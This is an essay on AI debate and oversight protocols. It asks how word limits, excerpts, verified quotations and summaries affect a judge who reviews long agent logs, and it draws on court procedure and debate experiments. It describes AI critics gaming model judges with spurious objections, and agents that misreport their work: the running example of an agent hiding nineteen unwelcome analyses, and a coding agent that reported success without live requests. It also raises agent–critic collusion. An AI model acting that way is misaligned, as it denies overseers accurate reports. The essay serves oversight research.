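Word limits can also make the judge miss subtle errors, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because their critic may be unable to explain them in enough depth for the judge to understand. A tight limit therefore protects correct answers from bluster but lets some well-hidden mistakes through. A related test suggests that this judge was hard to convince of the truth in any case. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. Too little room to explain could have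 a similar effect, but they did not test this.

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another training experiment from the same period, which used a similar game on easier mathematics problems. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. The generator in that experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, and its private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Given these differences, the better result at Google DeepMind can't be attributed to the word limit alone.

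A dishonest critic may be acceptable in training. The developer keeps only the generator's first answer and throws the critiques away, so Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind what the critic says as long as the solutions improve. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. But this reasoning doesn't apply when people want a verdict on one piece of work, because a spurious objection could persuade the judge to reject a sound report.

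The experiment also does not test compressing a long record. The judge read the whole solution and the whole critique, so the limit restrained the critic but did not save the judge much reading. And 150 words is generous for criticising a one-page solution, but not a project with thousands of pages of logs.

### Why equal limits can be unfair

In one sample debate that Kenton and colleagues published, the problem is to find every *x* for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence. The generator correctly finds 64 and 1/4, and separately checks that no solution arises when the first term is zero. The critic objects, in about 80 words, that this check contradicts the rest of the argument. The objection is wrong, and the judge eventually says so, but only after writing more than 1,000 words and going over the same derivation several times.

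An objection can take far less work to make than to answer. When it does, equal word limits impose unequal burdens.

Suppose this time that the research agent did nothing wrong. The agent and the critic have 150 words each. The critic uses twelve of them to write, "The agent ran twenty analyses and reported only the one that worked." In fact, some of the other nineteen runs crashed, some were checks that the report mentions, and some answered a separate question the user had asked. To show this, the agent has to account for each run and cite the log. At 25 words a run, a full answer takes 475 words, but the agent has room for only six runs. The judge sees thirteen unexplained runs, and the critic still has 138 words for further accusations.

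The burden can also fall on the critic, though in this example it is much lighter. Suppose the agent is guilty and writes, "The other nineteen runs were only tests." The critic can refute this in 25 words by describing just one exception, such as a run that finished normally and produced an unwelcome result. An accusation that something is wrong somewhere is much harder to refute than a false claim about every run, because the accused has to go through everything.

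Raising both word limits equally doesn't help the agent keep up with the critic. Suppose an objection takes 15 words and an adequate answer takes 60. With 150 words each, the critic can raise ten objections and the agent can fully answer two. With 600 words each, the critic can raise forty and the agent can answer ten, so the number left unanswered rises from eight to thirty. In general, if an objection takes *a* words and an answer takes *b*, the agent can answer at most *a*/*b* of the objections (a quarter in this example), however high the equal limits are. The judge could give unanswered objections less weight, but then true objections that went unanswered would also count for less.

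Courts have a partial protection against this. In a passage that Rokosky quotes, the Seventh Circuit ruled that a "skeletal" argument, "really nothing more than assertion", does not preserve a claim. The critic's twelve-word accusation would probably fail this test because it doesn't identify a single run. An AI judge could ignore any objection that doesn't cite a particular run or line of code. The critic would have to use more words for each accusation, which narrows the gap. The rule works only if the judge or software checks that the run exists and that the critic has described it correctly.

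### Replies, fewer claims and longer allowances

Appeals courts give the side that appeals 19,500 words, counting its reply, and the other side 13,000. The appellant also gets the last word. It would be a mistake to copy this for AI critique, where the critic is in the appellant's position. An appellant starts at a disadvantage because the appeals court defers to the trial court on the facts, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic started with an advantage and needed restraining. If only one side gets a reply, it should probably be the side defending the answer.

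A reply seems most useful when the judge cannot check an objection alone, which fits the results with the weakened judge. In one sample debate from those runs, the critic told the judge to look hard at the calculation of a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The generator replied in about 70 words that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in the generator's favour. Rebuttals added nothing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic was free to agree with the solution. There may be less for a rebuttal to correct when the critic doesn't have to attack. A reply also has to be long enough, and another 150 words would be too few for an agent that needs 475.

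Limiting the number of claims deals more directly with a critic who makes many accusations that take little effort. If the critic may raise only one objection and the answer takes 60 words, a 150-word limit is ample. The risk is that the critic picks the wrong objection and the judge never hears the right one. A one-objection limit also works poorly for a report with many small errors that add up, and it doesn't prevent one broad accusation that covers nineteen runs. Courts mostly leave the choice of arguments to the lawyers, though Rokosky quotes judges who urge them to prune their arguments.

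Allowing more words on request suits complicated cases, but somebody has to decide which requests are justified. A court can rely to some extent on a lawyer's account of why the case is unusual. An AI debater in training would learn to ask every time if asking carried no penalty and extra words helped it win. Kenton and colleagues avoid this with a soft penalty on extra words. But a debater will still use extra words whenever they win enough votes to outweigh the penalty, whether or not they are true.

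It would be safer to let one side's word allowance depend on what the other side does. Appeals courts do something similar when both parties appeal, giving 15,300 words instead of 13,000 to the party that has to argue its own appeal and answer the other one in the same brief. In the running example, the critic could be required to name each run it thinks the agent hid, and the agent could get 25 words to answer for each named run. An accusation about nineteen runs would then give the agent the 475 words it needs, while a limit on the number of runs would keep the total manageable for the judge. This looks like the best of these remedies, but it is only a proposal. It also gives a dishonest agent more room to exploit verbosity bias, so it would need testing with debaters trained to win.

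A word limit also needs a rule for whether material that a party refers to counts towards it. Appeals courts disagree about whether to count the words when a party adopts part of another party's brief instead of repeating it. As Rokosky explains, the Federal Circuit counts them, but the Eighth and Tenth Circuits do not, partly because the judges have to read the other brief anyway. An AI debater could exploit the looser rule by writing "see log lines 4,000 to 9,000", which uses six words but gives the judge hours of reading. The stricter rule makes more sense for a judge who has one hour.

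## Excerpts from a record that stays open

In an American federal appeal, most of the evidence reaches the judges in the appendix, a volume of excerpts from the trial record that is separate from the briefs and doesn't count towards their word limits. The two sides choose the excerpts, but the judges can still consult the rest of the record. A judge with an hour to review thousands of pages of agent logs could use a similar arrangement.

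### The appendix in a federal appeal

Under Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the side that appealed prepares the appendix. It must contain the decision under appeal, the relevant entries from the trial court's list of filings, the relevant parts of the pleadings and findings, and any other parts of the record that either side wants to highlight (Second Circuit, *FRAP 30. Appendix to the Briefs*).

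The rule encourages the parties to agree on the contents. If they can't, the appellant has 14 days after the record is filed to send the other side a list of the parts it plans to include, along with a statement of the issues. The other side then has 14 days to name additional parts, which the appellant must include even if they damage its case.

The appellant normally pays for the appendix, though the court can later order the loser to reimburse the winner. If the appellant considers the opponent's additions unnecessary, it can say so, and the opponent must then advance the cost of including them. The court can also charge a party for any unnecessary material that party caused to be included. Each circuit must have sanctions for lawyers who "unreasonably and vexatiously" raise costs by including such material.

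These rules don't fully prevent padding. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Records on appeal*, a lawyer who appeals against settlements complains that opponents repeatedly pad the appendix with lower-court documents. The lawyer prefers the practice in the Seventh and Ninth Circuits, where each side submits its own appendix (called "excerpts of record" in the Ninth Circuit). Separate volumes stop a party from padding its opponent's selection, but the judges then have two selections to read.

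Rule 28 requires briefs to cite the parts of the record they rely on, by appendix page if the passage is in the appendix and by the original document's page if it isn't. Rule 30 requires transcript excerpts to show the original page numbers in brackets and to mark omissions with asterisks. A judge can therefore go from a sentence in the brief to the excerpt behind it, and from there to the surrounding pages of the transcript.

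Under the rule, the parties must not designate material unnecessarily "because the entire record is available to the court". Both the court and the parties may rely on parts of the record that nobody put in the appendix. The 1970 version in U.S. Reports' *Amendments to Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* already contains this principle. It makes a short appendix much safer, because a bad selection doesn't permanently remove anything from the case.

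### The right to complete a quotation

Trial courts have another protection against selective quotation, the rule of completeness. Suppose a suspect told the police, "The gun was mine, but I sold it in March," and the prosecutor presents only the first four words. Under the current text of *Rule 106* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by Counsel Stack, the defence can require the prosecutor to introduce the rest "at that time". The defence can also require any other statement that in fairness should be considered with the first, even if it isn't next to the quoted words.

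Capra and Richter (2020) describe the original rule as a right to interrupt an opponent's presentation to correct a misleading impression immediately, instead of waiting for one's turn. It covered only written and recorded statements, and courts disagreed about whether the ban on hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, could exclude the words needed to complete a statement. Capra and Richter thought the risk of cherry-picking was especially high in criminal trials, because prosecutors often use defendants' own statements.

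An amendment that took effect in December 2023 addressed both problems. A party can now complete a statement despite a hearsay objection, as the marked-up text in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* shows. The rule also covers spoken statements that nobody recorded. Some courts have reasoned that a party who misleads with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the rest, according to a federal committee's explanation that the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) reproduces.

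Together, these rules suggest a design for AI oversight. Both sides select excerpts and cite the exact location of each one, and the judge can open the rest of the record on demand. If a quotation is misleading, either side can attach the missing text to it. In the running example, the agent might quote the log entry where it chose its final analysis, and the critic could then require the nineteen discarded results to appear directly beneath it.

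### Quotations that software verifies

Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested part of this design. They are too old to show what AI models can do now, but they are still useful for studying how a judge copes with excerpts. In both, the debaters could read a science-fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge could not open the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted, which software confirmed were exact.

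The 2023 study by Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. In consultancy, the single expert had twice these limits so that the judge could receive the same amount of text per round. Quotations revealed an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies.

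So the judges in consultancies saw more of the story but made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. A consultant's claim lacks this support, so the consultant has to rely more on quotations.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with models. There were three rounds, and each argument could have at most 150 words from a debater or 300 from a consultant, which limited every transcript to 900 words. Quotations had no separate limit. Software labelled each quotation verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the most persuasive.

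| Study | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not measured (guessing gives 50%) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that judge and a model judge with no help.

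Khan and colleagues also tested which part of the debate helped the judge. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy, apparently because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments because they made debates easier for people to read. This is fairly good evidence for giving a judge excerpts instead of the parties' own descriptions of the record, at least when the answer depends on what a text says.

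Model judges sometimes gave weight to quotations labelled unverified, despite instructions not to, so it would be safer for software to remove quotations that fail verification than to label them. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, so asking a party for evidence is a poor substitute for being able to look it up.

In their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no benefit, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. The better results in 2024 suggest that this was a weakness of that debater and its prompt. But in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that the model judge in the second study believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made the 54% baseline unusually easy to beat. In a follow-up with a better-calibrated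 judge and trained debaters, judges still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

The benefit also seems to depend on having a hidden text to quote, as the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest.

### What a true quotation leaves open

A verified quotation shows that certain words appear in the record, but not that the rest of the record is consistent with them. For example, a single log entry can refute the claim that the agent ran only one analysis, but no single entry can prove it, because the claim is about the whole log. The quoted words may also be false, since an agent that wrote part of the log can accurately quote its own false statement.

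*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a true quotation would have misled the reader. A coding agent had to check a program's live connection to an outside service. It reported success because all four checks had passed, and the record confirmed that they had. But the record also showed that the program had reused a stored response and made no live requests. Software that verified the quotation about the four checks would have found nothing wrong.

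A lone expert can exploit this gap. Michael and colleagues examined every wrong verdict in their human debates and consultancies, about 25 of each, and could assign several causes to a single verdict. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to know what to ask for. Khan and colleagues reported the same failure in 74% of their consultancies with wrong verdicts. They explain that when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can hardly tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

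An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. This helped, but honest debaters often chose their quotations badly. In 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly in the 2023 study, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues blamed the honest debater's poor choice of quotations in 67% of the debates their judges got wrong.

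These percentages are shares of mistakes, and debate produced fewer mistakes overall, so they understate its advantage over consultancy. Multiplying them by the overall error rates gives a fairer comparison. In both studies, poor or missing evidence of this kind contributed to a wrong verdict in roughly 19% of all consultancies and 7–8% of debates. The consultancy figure includes both dishonest consultants who hid evidence and honest ones who quoted badly. The figures depend on small samples and on the researchers' judgment about causes, but the two studies agree closely. Letting an opponent add text seems to have prevented more than half of these failures.

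The right did not help when the point did not appear in any short passage. In the 2024 study, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations in 26% of the debates that judges decided wrongly. The same could easily happen with agent logs. There may be no single line that records that the agent searched for a surprising result, so the critic may have to show a pattern across all twenty analyses.

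In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 study, the judge stopped after the opening round, before either side could answer the other's quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round. The rule of completeness is stricter because it requires the missing text to appear at the same time as the misleading quotation.

### Finding the missing passage in a long record

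The stories in the 2023 study averaged about 6,300 tokens, while the agent run in *Transect* was 13 million tokens, about two thousand times as long. An opponent has to find a missing passage before adding it, which is much harder in a record of this size.

Sun and colleagues tested how well models find such evidence. A model acting as a monitor reads an agent's work and flags decisions that the user should check. The researchers built three tests with 100 examples each:

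- They deleted requirements from a software specification, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the specification no longer mentioned.
- They made five changes to each program that contradicted its documentation but passed the existing tests, and the monitor had to find them.
- They took real coding sessions and cut them off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

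They also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software, without a language model, divides the record into pieces and keeps the source location of each. For an agent's history, it groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response. It then groups these activities by task and links the related ones. The result resembles an indexed appendix compiled by neutral software instead of by the parties.

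On the real coding sessions, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the graph than with the original history, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Seven also got better at identifying the decision itself, while GPT-5.6 Terra got slightly worse. Even with the graph, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 37% to 61% of sessions.

Longer records were harder. For three of the models, the average share without the graph fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Half of those sessions had fewer than about 86,000 tokens, which is still tiny compared with the largest agent runs.

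False alarms were also common. In a separate test, half of the coding sessions contained nothing the user needed to know about. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 84% of these harmless sessions, while GLM-5.3's false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16% and its detection of real problems rose from 46% to 54%. A critic like Luna would often request additional excerpts that the judge didn't need.

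Understanding why a passage matters can be harder than finding it. In the two tests based on specifications and code, 69% to 81% of the failures happened after the monitor had seen the relevant evidence. In the test on coding sessions, all of them did, but this is weak evidence because the monitor received the complete history there. An opponent may read the decisive line, miss its significance, and never show it to the judge.

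None of this was a debate, and the agents were not trying to defeat the monitor. Training to win might make a critic search harder, but it might also lead an agent to spread the evidence across more of the record.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks with and without it. One task was close to the running example. The agent compared two training methods but tried many settings for one and a single setting for the other. Without the tool, it recommended the method it had searched more thoroughly and did not qualify the comparison. With the tool, it disclosed the unequal search. This is encouraging, but there was only one run with the tool and one without. The tool also prompted the agent to review its work, which may have helped as much as the graph did.

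If a critic adds nothing to the agent's excerpts, the judge has to decide how much that silence means. Let *p* be the probability, before the debate, that the record contains a passage contradicting the agent. Let *f* be the probability that the critic would find and quote such a passage if it existed. If the critic stays silent, the probability that the passage exists becomes

*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

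Suppose *p* is 50%. If the critic finds 90% of such passages, its silence lowers the probability to about 9%. If it finds 40%, the probability is still about 38%. The protection from the right to add text therefore depends on how well the opponent can search. Developers could estimate *f* by planting contradictions in sample records and counting how many the critic quotes. The estimate would be too high if the critic had a reason to stay silent about real contradictions, such as cooperation with the agent.

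### Letting the judge look things up

An appellate judge who doubts both sides' excerpts can read the record itself. An AI judge with little time could instead be allowed to ask a few factual questions about the record, but a small experiment with invented worlds suggests that this can make verdicts worse.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional continents, each described in about a page. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge could not read the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of the same model whether the text supported a particular claim. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

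| Questions allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worst with two questions, and both still did worse with five than with none. The larger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, but this test covered only 39 debates. At its error rate without questions, it would have made fewer than one mistake in 39 debates anyway.

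About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", which damaged the honest debater's case.

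About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received confirmation that it was true, and treated this as support for the debater's answer.

The checker's errors are stronger evidence about this particular set-up than about open records in general. A judge who saw the sentence about the penalty could have noticed that it didn't mention a dispute. But showing the text would not stop a judge from giving credit for a true but irrelevant statement. A debater might win trust with several verified quotations that have little to do with the question. The models are old, and the larger judge had almost no room to improve, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

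An open record would probably work better if each search returned the original passage with its surrounding text, and if both sides could comment before the judge relied on it. The honest side could then point out that a confirmed fact is irrelevant, or add the passage that qualifies it. Nobody seems to have tested this full arrangement. The closest evidence may be the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which excerpts helped people who could also consult the story.

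## Summaries and who writes them

Software can confirm that an excerpt matches the record word for word, but it can't check a summary this way, so the judge has to trust the summary's writer or rely on someone else who has read the original. The writer could be one of the parties, both parties together, a neutral assistant, or a chain of AI models that summarises parts of the record and then summarises the summaries.

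### What summaries leave out

Models leave out a lot when they summarise long records. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise the files of 100 lawsuits, mostly recent civil rights cases. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They compared each summary with one by legal experts, using a 26-item checklist covering, for example, the filing date, the parties and any settlement. About 67% of the details given by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, matched the expert's, but it included only 55% of the expert's details. Ten of the 12 models showed a gap of at least ten points in the same direction, so omission was a bigger problem than invention. The models handled filing dates well and settlements badly. Most did worse on longer files, though GPT-5 did not.

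These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. An expert's summary is only one reasonable selection, so a mismatch with it isn't always an error. But *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found at least one hallucination, meaning content that the dialogue didn't support, in 70.3% of 192 dialogue summaries.

Access to the full record is less useful to a judge who doesn't realise that the summary has left something out, and omissions are hard to notice from the summary alone. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a model answered 1,540 questions about long conversations using only summaries of them, and got 378 wrong. In 41% of these errors, the summaries it consulted did not contain the answer. In others, the summariser had replaced a specific fact with a vague one, such as "Sweden" with "her home country". The paper also introduces a component that decides whether the summaries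 are good enough or the system should go back to the original conversation. On the 378 questions, it relied on the summaries 106 times, but they contained the necessary information in only ten of those cases.

### How far readers follow a summary

Summaries can also change what readers think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The attitudes of people who saw a summary were about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its position than those of people who saw none. Summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies, while those that stressed benefits had no significant effect on it.

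A smaller experiment found a much larger effect. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. But the researchers had chosen summaries that greatly changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind this work, shows that such large changes are unusual. Four small or older models changed the tone of 15% to 35% of product reviews, mostly from positive to neutral, and switched it between positive and negative in only about 2% to 4% of cases.

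The 32-point difference therefore shows how large an effect a badly slanted summary can have. This is more relevant to debate than to shopping, because a debater trained to win might have a reason to reverse the meaning of what it summarises, while a model summarising reviews has no particular reason to do so. Neither experiment had a right answer to score readers against, so they measure how much the summaries influenced readers, not how much accuracy readers lost.

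### A summary by one party

American trial courts let a party summarise its own evidence, on certain conditions. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* (2024), one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of documents, recordings or photographs that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the court may order it to produce them in court.

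The current wording took effect in December 2024. According to the drafting committee's note in the Federal Rules of Evidence, some courts had told juries that these summaries were not evidence, some had required the underlying documents to be in evidence too, and others had refused a summary because the documents already were. The amendment rejects all three positions. The judge can still exclude a summary that is inaccurate or argumentative if the risk of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

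The committee expects the summary will usually be the only evidence about those documents that the judge or jury examines. The main protection against a misleading summary is therefore the opponent's access to the originals, because the opponent has a reason to look for omissions and can check the originals to find them.

Suppose the research agent condenses its logs into two pages and writes, "After some exploratory checks, I ran the main analysis." This is arguably true, but it omits nineteen unwelcome results. A critic with the full logs can point out the omission if it has enough time and skill to search them, which it also needs when the agent chooses excerpts. If the developer saves money by giving the critic only the two pages, nobody will point out the omission.

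Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how a writer's role affects a summary. They used 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarised every decision four times. For criminal cases, the models wrote once with no role and once each as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. For private cases, lawyers for the two sides replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The prompts required the judge to be impartial and the prosecutor to consider facts on both sides. They required the lawyers to present arguments that supported their client and to rebut likely counterarguments.

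In a preliminary test, a second model scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they omitted compared with expert summaries from the law blog *Swissblawg*. The summaries o1 wrote as a judge, which were supposed to be impartial, averaged about 6.5. Those it wrote as a prosecutor scored 0.15 higher, and those it wrote as three kinds of lawyer scored about half a point higher. The scores probably reflect ordinary shortening as well as bias, since even the judge's summaries scored high.

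The main test used two models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, as graders. GPT-4o listed the facts in each decision and the steps in the court's reasoning. The graders labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side (the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private ones), then checked whether each summary included it. The favourability score is the share of favourable items a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones. A summary that included 60% of the facts that helped the defence and 50% of those that hurt it would score +10 percentage points. The table gives the average scores for criminal cases.

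| Writer | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as defence lawyer | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Model as prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Model as judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Model with no role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| *Swissblawg* experts | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The prosecutor's summaries were the least favourable to the defence on all four measures, despite the instruction to consider both sides. But the gap between the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's summaries was only one or two points for facts and about seven for reasoning, no larger than the typical variation between different ways of running the grading. On facts, the summaries written without a role were even more favourable to the defence than the defence lawyer's. In private cases, the gaps between the two lawyers' summaries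 were at most 2.5 points, and the graders disagreed about which lawyer's summaries of the court's reasoning favoured the plaintiff more.

Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and saw a much bigger difference. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. They agreed with each other only moderately in criminal cases and less in private ones.

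Most of the slant was probably in emphasis and argument, which a count of included facts cannot measure. The lawyers' summaries contained fewer facts overall than the neutral ones, yet o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, about twice as long as its summaries with no role. The extra words were probably argument. If so, an opponent who checks a summary only for missing facts will overlook much of what is wrong with it. That would support keeping argument out of the summary and leaving it to the parties' speeches.

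Models did most of the grading in this study, and nobody decided a case from the summaries, so it doesn't show that the slant would change a verdict. The models summarised court opinions, in which the facts were already settled, whereas an agent summarising its own disputed logs would have more to leave out.

A judge could instead read a summary from each side. If the judge is a model, this creates another opening for judge hacking. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that extra length and a confident tone reliably shifted model judges' choices between summaries, even when the summaries were otherwise identical. Labels saying who wrote a summary also affected the judges. The judges were much steadier when they had to write notes on each summary, supported by passages from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. This precaution is sensible,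 but consulting the source takes some of the time that the summaries were meant to save.

### A summary that both parties accept

If the agent and the critic must agree on one summary, each can block the other's false statements before they reach the judge, though both would need the full logs to do this. The judge reads less than with two rival summaries and can treat the agreed facts as settled.

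When the parties negotiate a summary, they tend to remove the wording that matters most. Suppose the critic wants to write that the agent "discarded" nineteen analyses, and the agent prefers "completed preliminary checks". They might settle on "the agent ran other analyses that do not appear in the report", from which the judge can't tell whether anything went wrong. It would be better to let the parties list the points they can't agree on, with each side's version and a reference to the log.

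An error in a joint summary is likely to survive if neither party notices it or if it suits both, because neither will object. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a weak judge accepted almost every answer that the two advisers agreed on. A joint summary is therefore a poor choice when the agent and the critic might cooperate against the judge. Either party could also delay a decision by refusing to sign, so the judge would need a fallback, such as a separate summary from each side.

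### A neutral assistant

Appellate judges get neutral summaries from their law clerks, who are usually recent law graduates. Before oral argument, a clerk may write a bench memo, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) describes as mostly a summary of the two sides' briefs, often only a page or two long. The memo gives the facts, issues and arguments, and points out matters that need clarifying. Some judges also want a recommendation, while others don't want the clerk to express any view.

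The handbook tells clerks to present the evidence for each side when the facts are in dispute, and to keep their own opinions from influencing the account. Clerks must check the lawyers' citations before repeating them. Some judges require a source for every factual statement so that they can read the original in context. But Georgetown Law's *The Appellate Court Bench Memorandum* (2019) quotes a warning against a memo so thorough that the judge would have done better to read the briefs and the record.

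A memo based on the briefs can only be as complete as the briefs. If the critic never found the nineteen analyses, an assistant who summarises the debate won't mention them. An assistant who reads the logs might find them, but has the same search problem as the critic and less reason to keep looking.

Justice Louis Brandeis refused to use bench memos because he thought he owed the lawyers a mind "unscratched by the scribblings of clerks". *Advice from the Bench (Memo)* (Johnson, Stras and Black, 2014) recounts this and measures how a later Supreme Court justice, Harry Blackmun, used such memos. In 40 cases, his clerks' memos suggested 230 questions, and he asked 94 of them. He might have thought of some of these himself, but the memos clearly influenced the hearing.

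Johnson and colleagues also review research on the "cert pool", in which one clerk writes a memo for several justices on whether the Supreme Court should hear a case. Over four terms, the justices' decisions matched the clerk's recommendation more than 98% of the time. When the clerk recommended hearing the case, they matched just under 70% of the time. The lower figure is more informative, because the court refuses nearly all requests and most refusals are easy.

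*Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence that clerks affect votes. It estimates clerks' politics from their donations and relies on justices hiring clerks well in advance, which helps to separate the clerks' influence from changes in the justice's own views. It estimates that a justice would cast about 4% more conservative votes with their most conservative clerks than with their most liberal ones. The effect was 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in high-profile cases and 22% in legally significant ones.

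Bonica and colleagues found that clerks influenced justices more in major cases than in minor ones, and suggest that clerks mostly persuade justices openly. If clerks mainly slanted summaries that the justices were too busy to check, their influence should be largest in minor cases. The study covers everything clerks do, not just memos, so it is weak evidence of how much a slanted memo matters. But it does suggest that an assistant who gives recommendations can become another advocate, so an AI assistant should probably summarise without recommending a verdict.

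The parties can also influence a neutral summariser through what they give it to read. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake reviews, because the software picks out common themes and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. Similarly, an agent could write "preliminary test only" beside each of the nineteen analyses, and a summariser might report this as the main pattern in the logs.

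Lawyers usually don't see the clerk's memo, so they can't correct it. In AI oversight, the judge could instead show the assistant's summary to both sides and let each point out an error or omission in a few words, with a reference to the log. The parties would then do much of the checking that Rule 1006 relies on, without either of them writing the summary.

### Summaries of summaries

The record may be too long for any single assistant to read. Recursive summarisation divides it into parts, summarises each part, and then summarises groups of summaries until one remains. The method was especially useful when models could read only a few thousand words at a time. By 2025 some models could read a million tokens, enough for many legal files but far less than the 13-million-token agent run in *Transect*.

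If each level of summary cuts the text to a tenth of its length, four levels reduce 13 million tokens to 1,300, or about 1,000 words. If each level keeps a particular detail with a probability of 80%, the chance that it reaches the judge is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Updating one running summary as new material arrives is riskier for early details. With 130 parts of 100,000 tokens each, a detail from the first part has to survive 129 rewrites. Even if each rewrite keeps it with a probability of 99%, it reaches the end only about 27% of the time. These calculations assume that losses are independent and that the detail appears only once. Telling the summarisers what to look for should improve the odds.

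*ConCise* (2026) makes the general point with information theory. Let *Z* be a fact from part *k* of the record, and let σ*ₖ* be the running summary after that part. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; σ*ₖ*) measures how much the summary reveals about the fact. If later parts don't mention the fact again, then

*I*(*Z*; σ*ₖ*) ≥ *I*(*Z*; σ*ₖ*₊₁) ≥ *I*(*Z*; σ*ₖ*₊₂) ≥ …

Rewriting a summary can preserve or reduce its information about *Z*, but cannot restore what an earlier step lost. *ConCise* avoids repeated loss by writing a short conclusion for each step and never rewriting it, so the text gets longer with every step.

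*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) compared recursive summaries with three alternatives, including giving the model all the documents at once. Evaluators rated the recursive summary the best of the four 13 times and the worst 44 times. The recursive summaries became more abstract at higher levels and often dropped names and numbers. Reading the whole record at once is therefore usually better when it fits in the model's context window.

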